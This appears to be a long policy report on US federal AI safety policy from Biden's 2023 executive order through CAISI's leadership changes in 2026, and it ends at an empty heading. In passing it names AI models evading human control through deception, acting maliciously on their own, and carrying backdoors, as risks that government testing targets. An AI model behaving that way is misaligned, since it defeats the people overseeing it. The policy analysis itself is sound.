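# How complete was the US federal retreat from AI safety after January 2025?

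## What the federal government did about AI safety before 2025, and what would count as retreat

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The US federal government took up this work largely through presidential orders. Joe Biden issued the broadest of them, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Within five months, his vice president had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and his commerce secretary had removed "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the federal office that tests new models.

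Despite these events, federal staff kept testing unreleased models in 2025, and the government added new kinds of review in 2026, so Washington did not abandon AI safety altogether. Judging how complete the retreat was requires a comparison with what the government did before 2025, which was less than the fame of Biden's order suggests.

### What Biden ordered

Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), set out eight principles. The first was safety and security, and the others covered competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. Because the order covered so much, a later government could drop its work on discrimination and keep its work on weapons.

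Most of the instructions went to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether a model could help produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security.

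Section 4.2 was different because it applied to companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, were trained on broad data, could be used in many contexts, and performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

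Such a company had to keep the government informed about three matters:

- its training runs, planned or under way, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST finished its guidelines, the third item covered the results of any tests the company had already run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run none had no results to report. Section 4.2 required disclosure, but it set no standard that a model had to meet and gave officials no power to delay a release.

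Biden also set provisional thresholds. The reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

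### The legal basis, and how much was in force

Even under Biden, the only safety duty that bound AI developers, a requirement to report to the government, rested on a national-defence argument. A president needs legal authority to impose such a duty, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies in order to study whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which was responsible for the reporting requirement, explained in the Federal Register (2024) why the law applied to AI models. It said that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage, and whether an adversary could use them to develop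 weapons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the power once, on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, a BIS press release from September 2024, describes this as a "pilot survey".

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required regular reporting. Each quarter, a company over the thresholds would have emailed BIS a notice of the large training runs and clusters it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this each quarter for seven more quarters. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and the number of companies over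 the thresholds at zero to 15. It also conceded that the training threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. When Biden left office, the companies BIS had selected had answered one survey but were not required to report quarterly. The public would have learned little from the survey or from quarterly reports, because the Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential unless the President finds that withholding them would harm the national defence.

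### The memorandum of October 2024

Biden set out the government's role in testing models in a separate document, a national security memorandum on AI that he signed on 24 October 2024. His 2023 order had called for the memorandum, according to the think tank CSIS in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The memorandum made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time (White House, 2024). AISI had signed testing agreements with developers earlier that year. The memorandum gave it 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release.

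Those tests were to focus on whether models could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, autonomously carry out malicious behaviour, or automate the creation of other models that can do these things. The National Security Agency was to build up classified testing for cyber risks, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear risks. AISI also had to write guidance for developers, including on the use of models to harass or impersonate people, and send the President a yearly report on the findings of its assessments. Eight departments and agencies were told to prioritise safety research, which could include interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs.

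All of the testing depended on the companies' consent. The two-model target was "subject to private sector cooperation", and developers could decline without breaking any rule. Under the memorandum, testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks was a fixed part of AISI's job, while testing for risks to civil rights, privacy and free expression was to happen "as appropriate".

### What Trump revoked

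Trump's first move was to revoke Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025), an order that barely mentions AI. It is mostly a long list of Biden's decisions to be rescinded, and Trump later put their number at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is item (ggg), between an order on Covid vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, and do not mention AI.

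He gave a reason three days later in Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that existing AI policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and he gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for it. The words "safe" and "risk" do not appear in the text, except in the title of Biden's order.

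The instructions in Trump's order were milder than its rhetoric. He told his advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, identify any actions that conflicted with the new policy, and have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind them "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". A NIST guideline could therefore outlast the Biden order that had produced it. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

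The 2024 memorandum was not on the list of revocations. Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, with recommendations due in 45 days, but this did not repeal them. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) marks the order as "now defunct", whereas AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* has no such label. The missing label is only weak evidence that the memorandum survived the review.

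Revoking Biden's order relieved companies of very little that they had been doing. The instruction to Commerce to demand reports lapsed, which removed the main support for the quarterly rule, since the rule cited the order among its authorities. NIST's guidelines and AISI's tests had never bound private developers. The underlying legal powers also outlasted the order. An executive order cannot repeal the Defense Production Act. Biden had also wanted a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models, and had based it on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. Trump confirmed that this emergency "remains in effect" in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

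Trump's revocation mostly ended a move towards binding rules that was still at an early stage. BIS expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as the technology advanced, although it noted that the Secretary could slow that growth by adjusting them. The quarterly duty would have begun to matter as more models crossed the thresholds. Biden had also told officials to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure.

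### Three readings of the record

This report examines whether the federal retreat from AI safety after January 2025 was complete. We call the view that Washington abandoned safety "repudiation". Paulo Carvao (2025) comes close to this view in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School. He treats the renaming of AISI as a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards a vision that puts innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". But he calls this a "pivot", which is weaker than abandonment, and he wrote on 3 July 2025, before the administration published its action plan.

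The opposite view, relabelling, is that the same work continued under another name. The law firm Steptoe (2025) raised it after the plan appeared, under the heading "AI Safety By Another Name?". Its lawyers found that the administration avoided the phrase "AI safety" while taking up subjects that "will be familiar to experts from the AI safety world". Carvao and Steptoe disagree partly because he relies on an institution's name and they rely on a list of planned tasks.

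On the narrowing reading, the government kept the part of AI safety that concerns national security and dropped the rest. Steptoe's note also gives some support to this reading, since its lawyers observed that the plan ties safety closely to national security and predicted that new binding rules would arise from national security concerns. Narrowing can be distinguished from relabelling by checking what happened to subjects without a defence rationale, such as discrimination, privacy and the use of models to harass people. If the government dropped these subjects but continued tests for cyberattacks and weapons, it narrowed its safety work rather than just relabelling it.

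Two features of the Biden record complicate that test. First, the reporting duty already had a defence justification, and the two-model target already concentrated on threats to national security, so some of the narrowing predates Trump. Second, Biden's officials counted a model that deceives its overseers, or acts maliciously on its own, as a security problem, so a government that cares only about national security could go on testing for loss of human control.

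### Six measures

No single indicator can settle how complete the retreat was, so the cases below all use the same six indicators and compare each with January 2025.

| Measure | What to look for | Position in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | Whether officials name AI safety as a goal, and what they include in it | Biden had put safety and security first among eight principles |
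| Binding duties | What companies must do or report | One mandatory survey completed; quarterly reporting only proposed |
| The institution | Staff, money and leadership of AISI and its successor | AISI, inside NIST, was the developers' main contact for testing |
| Testing of models | Which models federal staff test, and for which risks | Voluntary, with a target of at least two unreleased models by April 2025 |
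| Research | What safety research agencies carry out or fund | Eight departments and agencies had instructions to prioritise it |
| Publication of results | What outsiders can read | Survey answers confidential; AISI's yearly report due to the President |

In a complete retreat, all six would fall. Within each case, an activity may have ended, continued, changed only its name, or started afresh. An activity counts as ended only if someone was carrying it out. Plans that officials dropped, such as quarterly reporting, are a separate kind of loss.

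The measures give very different results for the action plan of July 2025. Its language looks like repudiation, because the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in its 28 pages. It does not look like a retreat on research or testing, since it has passages on interpretability and on keeping AI systems under control, and it calls for evaluations of cyber and weapons risks. It barely changes binding duties; Steptoe found that most of its safety-related items were guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations.

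## The Paris summit of February 2025 and later US statements abroad

Three weeks after revoking Biden's order, Trump sent Vice President JD Vance to the AI Action Summit in Paris. It was the third in a series of international meetings on AI, after Britain's "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea's summit in Seoul in May 2024. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had already moved the agenda from safety towards investment and adoption, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains, so Vance's hosts shared part of his view.

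AISI's technical staff, who were federal specialists in testing models, were not due to travel with him. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported this on 7 February, citing three unnamed sources. A spokesperson for the White House science office told Reuters that the delegation would include two of the office's officials, Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan. The report described only the plan for technical staff, so it does not rule out that someone else from AISI attended.

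### Vance's case against regulation

In his speech on 11 February, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told delegates that he would talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the theme at Bletchley Park. He made four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, AI must stay free from ideological bias, and the administration's policy would favour workers.

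Vance argued that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He also questioned the motives behind calls for regulation, saying that the people who demand it most aggressively are very often those who already lead the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

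This argument works best against rules that small firms cannot afford to follow. It is weaker against Biden's reporting requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security had expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the reporting thresholds, so the "grad students" Vance promised to protect would have had nothing to report. A rule can also help a large company and still prevent harm, so an incumbent's motive for supporting it does not settle whether it is a good rule.

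Vance took his examples of bad regulation from Europe. He said the EU's Digital Services Act forced American companies to take down content and police "so-called misinformation", and that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, left smaller firms with endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines. Neither law is about AI safety, and he did not mention the EU's AI Act. He warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. But he did not reject all international rules, and called for rules that foster AI rather than strangle it.

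Vance mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised that AI systems developed in America would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict citizens' free speech. He therefore thought the government should care about what models produce, but he was concerned with political slant and censorship, whereas Biden's order had covered discrimination and civil rights.

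### The dangers Vance accepted

Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" in a passage about power plants and chip factories. About three minutes later, he said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He said the administration would "block such efforts, full stop", protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse", and stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people".

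He closed by recalling that he had held a sabre that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands", and compared AI to them. He added that his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

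In all these passages the danger comes from a hostile user. The comparison with the sabre does not cover a system that malfunctions or escapes control despite its owner's good intentions, a risk AISI was required to test for under Biden's 2024 memorandum. Vance also dismissed the fear that AI would replace workers, saying it "will never replace human beings". His speech therefore supports the narrowing reading better than the repudiation reading, though even in his security passages he did not mention biological weapons or the testing of American models.

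### The declaration and the two refusals

The summit's declaration, whose full text the Prime Minister of Canada published, has 60 signatories: 58 states, including China, India and France, together with the European Union and the African Union Commission. They agreed on six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
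- innovation without market concentration;
- good effects on jobs;
- environmental sustainability;
- international coordination on governance.

The practical measures included a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories for its effects on work. On safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that gaining the benefits of AI depends on "advancing Trust and Safety". They set no limits on models and did not agree to test them.

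The United States did not sign the summit declaration. Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* reported that Washington did not immediately explain why, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to give its reasons. The available explanations are second-hand. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Unique Tokens' unattributed article *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* cites an unnamed official from a signatory country who was present for the talks and also pointed to multilateralism. These objections are consistent with Trump's attack on "engineered social agendas" in his January order. Neither account says that the Americans objected to the passages on safety.

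Britain refused to sign for nearly the opposite reason. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that her government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and Britain signed other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to identify what the government disagreed with in the text.

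The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, also urged countries not to sign the declaration because it considered the text vague and unambitious. A government could therefore refuse to sign because it cared too little about safety or because it wanted stronger safety commitments. This makes the American refusal weak evidence of a retreat from safety work, though it is good evidence of hostility to multilateral governance.

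### Comparison with Bletchley and Seoul

The United States had signed the main declarations at both earlier summits. In Paris it declined to join other governments in signing a statement that praised those summits, but it signed the declaration in New Delhi a year later.

| Summit | Theme | Signatories | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety | 29 | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety | 11 | Signed |
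| Paris, February 2025 | Action | 60 | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Impact | 88 when announced | Signed |

The two earlier summits had also led to specific safety work. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a series of scientific reports on AI safety, and AI companies made safety commitments for their frontier models at Seoul. CSIS found that many of those companies had complied by the time of the Paris summit, though none presented its safety framework there. The US refusal to sign the Paris declaration did not cancel the reports or the companies' commitments. Because the declaration was non-binding, the United States withheld only its public endorsement.

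### New Delhi, February 2026

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, led the American delegation to the next summit, in India. The other members named in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) were under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments and Ambassador Sergio Gor. The delegation's main message was that other countries should build their own AI capabilities on American chips, cloud services and models.

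Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, entrenches incumbents and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He welcomed the changes in the summits' themes but doubted that they were "much more than cosmetic", because too many international forums still had an atmosphere of fear. He was thus accusing other governments of relabelling, a charge that Steptoe's lawyers had raised about the US government.

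But Kratsios also called regulatory and other frameworks that protect the public interest "necessary" to earn people's trust in AI. He said the administration wanted to help legislators write a national framework that would protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers, families and communities. He dismissed "speculative risks" but accepted several kinds of social harm as proper subjects for policy. Few of these aims relate to defence, which complicates the view that federal AI safety policy narrowed to defence concerns.

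Kratsios also announced an initiative on "industry-led, open, and secure" standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) identifies the initiative as the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's successor. He was therefore promoting security work by the former safety institute in the same speech that criticised safety as a focus of policy.

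Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but the United States still signed its declaration. The preamble calls for "further international cooperation", according to the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed. By 12 March, Brookings put the number at 91, perhaps because more had joined.

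The signatories described "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as a foundation for trust and for economic and social benefits, but made no concrete commitments. The documents they took note of included a charter on spreading access to AI, which Business Today (2026) reported was voluntary and non-binding. Brookings suggested that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while continuing to oppose binding international rules and new governing bodies. This would explain how Kratsios could reject global governance at a summit whose declaration his government signed. It also fits the dialogue on advanced AI that the United States agreed with China in September 2026, which required no global body.

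### The safety report and the network of institutes

The clearest withdrawal was from the scientific reports commissioned at Bletchley. The second edition, published in February 2026, was *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which reviewed the evidence on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who chaired the report, confirmed that the United States had declined to back it, although it had backed the previous edition.

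This refusal is better evidence of the US position on safety than the refusal in Paris, because the report has no section of diplomatic promises on diversity or the environment, and the independent experts had full discretion over its content. Backing it would not have bound Washington to a new rule. But the practical loss is harder to measure, because the refusal did not stop American agencies from doing similar work. Brookings lists model evaluations among the report's subjects, and CAISI was already carrying out such evaluations.

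The United States did not leave the international network of government AI safety institutes. Brookings wrote in March 2026 that CAISI "still convenes" the network, which is evidence of continued participation. But Brookings describes no meetings or joint tests, so we can't judge from its account how active the Americans were.

### From the speech to policy

In Paris, Vance promised that the administration would ensure the most powerful AI systems were built in the United States with American chips, keep American AI free from ideological bias, give workers a "seat at the table" and block adversaries' misuse of AI. He also said the coming action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". Trump had already ordered that plan in January, so on this point Vance was describing existing policy.

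Vance announced no decision about AISI, its agreements with developers or NIST's guidelines. He spoke ten weeks before AISI's deadline for seeking tests of unreleased models but did not mention the deadline. His speech was addressed to foreign leaders, and ending the tests would have required an instruction to the agency. His security promises also gave officials a reason to keep testing, because the government needs some way to judge which capabilities are dangerous if it is to stop adversaries from acquiring them.

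Domestic guidance soon departed from the language used in Paris. Brookings points out that in April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient" and to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". The guidance covered the government's own use of AI and placed no general safety duty on developers. But it kept the word "safe" and included protections that a government interested only in national security could have dropped.

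The speech was a better guide to AISI's renaming. CSIS reported widespread rumours at the summit that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute within days, and the United States renamed its own in June.

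## From AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), confirming the rumours about its name that had circulated in Paris. He also published a list of six tasks for the center. Comparing those tasks with AISI's original mission shows what changed better than the new name does.

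### AISI's original mission

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced AISI in November 2023, the same week Biden signed his AI order. According to the Department of Commerce's founding press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide testing environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks and "address known impacts". The law firm Akin Gump, in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), listed two further subjects: reducing algorithmic discrimination and enabling AI that preserves privacy.

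Raimondo published a fuller strategy in May 2024, during the Seoul summit. According to her department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, it rested on two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. AISI planned to test advanced models, write guidelines for evaluating them and reducing their risks, and do technical research. Raimondo argued that "safety fosters innovation". She also announced a network of government safety institutes, building on AISI's work with Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European AI Office.

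Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as AISI's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. In March 2024 Kelly said she wanted the institute to focus on reducing the risks of models and on watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic content from real content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Much of the outside work went through a consortium, which had about 280 members roughly a year after Biden's order, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

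### Expected layoffs and a new agreement for outside researchers

Kelly left in early February 2025. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop: NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, and that the cuts would leave AISI "gutted". Staff were preparing for 497 job losses across NIST. Most probationary employees are recent hires, whom the government can dismiss more easily than established staff. AISI was little more than a year old, so it was probably more exposed to the cuts than NIST's older laboratories.

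These were predictions, and a second Axios story (2025) described what the cuts would do "if they go through". Neither story establishes how many AISI staff eventually lost their jobs. But the institute kept working. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, described CAISI as the main government body that tests models before their release.

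A former senior Commerce official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might have no short-term effect, but was more concerned that the government would have less visibility into the world's most powerful models. Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing, about three weeks before the layoff reports, saying that "they understand AI technology", according to Fortune (2025). The expected cuts came from a campaign to shrink the whole federal workforce, so they are weak evidence of a decision about AI safety in particular.

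Stronger evidence came in early March, when NIST sent consortium members an updated cooperative research and development agreement, the contract under which outside organisations work with a federal laboratory. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a Wired article, the new version no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. NIST asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also removed references to tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling synthetic material.

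The trade publication Biometric Update described this as an instruction to remove the three phrases from the scientists' "objectives", which sounds broader than a change to a list of skills. Either way, the agreement governed members' cooperation with AISI, so a university or company in the consortium could still study fairness on its own. But NIST had dropped practical work on identifying AI-generated content, as well as some vocabulary, three months before Lutnick changed the institute's name.

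Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, wrote that by April Trump's campaign against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. She noted that NIST had long guarded its reputation as an apolitical agency. Researchers can legitimately measure bias in a model's answers, but an instruction to reduce "ideological" bias gives them a political target without a method for measuring it.

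### Lutnick's six tasks

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick justified the change by saying that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He gave no example of censorship by the institute. He also promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but AISI's guidelines and tests had always been voluntary.

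His task list was more specific. The table compares it with what AISI took on under Biden, including the testing duties in the 2024 memorandum.

| Subject | AISI under Biden | CAISI in June 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | Safety, security and testing of models | Security of AI systems; voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary, and open to outside evaluators | Kept |
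| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Tests of advanced models | Unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Models acting maliciously on their own | Named in the 2024 memorandum | Named only for adversaries' systems | Unclear for American models |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | A founding task | Absent | Dropped |
| Discrimination and privacy | Founding subjects | Absent | Dropped |
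| Relations with other countries | Cooperation among safety institutes | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation | Replaced in the mission |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a founding task | Capabilities, adoption, security flaws and influence | Added |
| International standards | Coordination with allies | US "dominance" | New aim |

CAISI kept its most important work on safety. Lutnick told it to negotiate voluntary agreements with AI developers and to lead evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. He named three risks, cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, all of which had been in Biden's memorandum. He also kept CAISI inside NIST and confirmed its role as industry's main point of contact for testing.

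Lutnick's intentions for loss of control are less clear. Biden had made it part of AISI's testing, whereas Lutnick mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' AI systems. He wrote that CAISI would focus on demonstrable risks "such as" the three he named, which left room for others. But the word "demonstrable" could exclude a danger that researchers consider plausible but have not yet observed. Kratsios later made a similar distinction in New Delhi when he dismissed "speculative risks".

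The subjects that disappeared had little to do with defence. Discrimination and privacy are the clearest examples, and their absence is what we would expect if the institute's work had narrowed to defence. Content authentication is harder to classify because foreign governments can use fake videos too. Lutnick asked CAISI to study "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems, but this does not cover a deceptive video made with an American model. Leaving these subjects out does not prohibit CAISI from studying them, however, and other parts of NIST could still work on them.

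The additions gave CAISI a second kind of job, which was to assess how capable foreign models were, how widely people had adopted them and whether they contained backdoors, hidden features that let someone bypass a system's security. Backdoors are a safety concern under most definitions. Measuring "the state of international AI competition" is economic intelligence, useful to a government but only indirectly related to preventing harm.

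Lutnick also told CAISI to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help secure US dominance of international AI standards. A foreign regulator aware of these instructions might discount CAISI's favourable assessment of an American model, even if the tests were sound.

### A change of priorities or a protective label

The changes to the mission support the view that Lutnick altered the institute's priorities. The day after Lutnick's announcement, Carvao wrote that it confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards while shifting the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both to free innovators from standards and to hold their systems to national security standards. Carvao's judgement a month later was harsher. Stanciuc (2026) also judged the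 renaming "more than cosmetic" in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

Nextgov put more weight on continuity, reporting that CAISI would still produce guidance and run evaluations, but in support of the administration's light-touch approach to regulation. On this view, the new name may have protected the work. In February, people close to NIST had expected the institute to lose most of its capacity, and the administration disliked the word "safety". By June, that word was gone from the institute's name, but the institute remained part of NIST and still had a mandate to test models.

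The evidence that Lutnick meant to protect the work is circumstantial. His praise for NIST's scientists suggests that he valued it, but he presented the change as a break with the past. He would have had reason to do that even if he was trying to save the agency from his own colleagues. Whatever his motive, evaluations for cyber and weapons risks survived under the new name, while work on discrimination, privacy and synthetic content was dropped from the mission, so each reading is right about part of AISI's work.

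Britain made a similar change without the same hostility to safety. When it renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the body would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation, Fortune reported. A government can therefore drop "safety" from an institute's name and social harms from its remit while still investing heavily in tests of dangerous capabilities. Funding and leadership are a better guide than name or remit to how much Washington valued the work that remained.

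### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He lost the job within days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected someone else. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

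Other reports attribute the decision to the White House. According to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, Burns had been leading CAISI for days when the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

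If the Post's explanation is right, CAISI lost a director with firsthand knowledge of frontier models because of a quarrel with one company. That would be a serious loss for a technical agency, but it would not show that the White House objected to testing. After all, Commerce had picked a researcher from the leading laboratories.

His replacement, Chris Fall, was a science administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a research organisation (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Although the Commerce Department had removed "safety" from the agency's name, its spokesman strongly endorsed testing, telling Mitchell that Fall would provide the scientific leadership to ensure that America "leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models".

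Fall resigned after three months. Commerce confirmed his departure on 20 July, and an official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The department's April statement, which Mitchell quoted, had called him "the next Director" without mentioning that the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director. He was also the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, where he had been sworn in only three weeks earlier.

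Commerce expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". More than three months later it still had not, the Associated Press reported on 8 November in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An acting head can keep tests running, and Raman has NIST's authority behind him. But CAISI depends on the trust of companies that show it unreleased models, and it has had to maintain those relationships through repeated changes of leadership.

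### A budget of $10 million

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press. Yet the United States is home to far more of the leading AI companies. The AP calls CAISI "tiny" and mentions staff departures, but gives no headcount.

One year's budget is not enough to tell whether the Trump administration cut CAISI's funding. But compared with Britain, the United States spends little on work that its own officials connect with national security. Lutnick added foreign models, security flaws and international competition to the work on American models, and each new assessment takes up the time of specialists who are expensive to hire.

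Testing has also become harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods would check only whether it booked the right flight, but an agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the correct result, so an evaluator has to examine every step.

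OpenAI has asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters in June 2026 that the unit could carry out sophisticated tests and already had relationships with leading companies, according to Hindustan Times. His praise deserves some caution because CAISI tests OpenAI's models. Analysts quoted in the same story thought developers might worry that national-security officials would delay their releases, and a civilian office that works by consent is less threatening. Vance's question in Paris about whom a safety rule benefits applies here too. Still, OpenAI was asking for its tester to be better equipped, and independent experts also considered CAISI underfunded.

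### The second renaming

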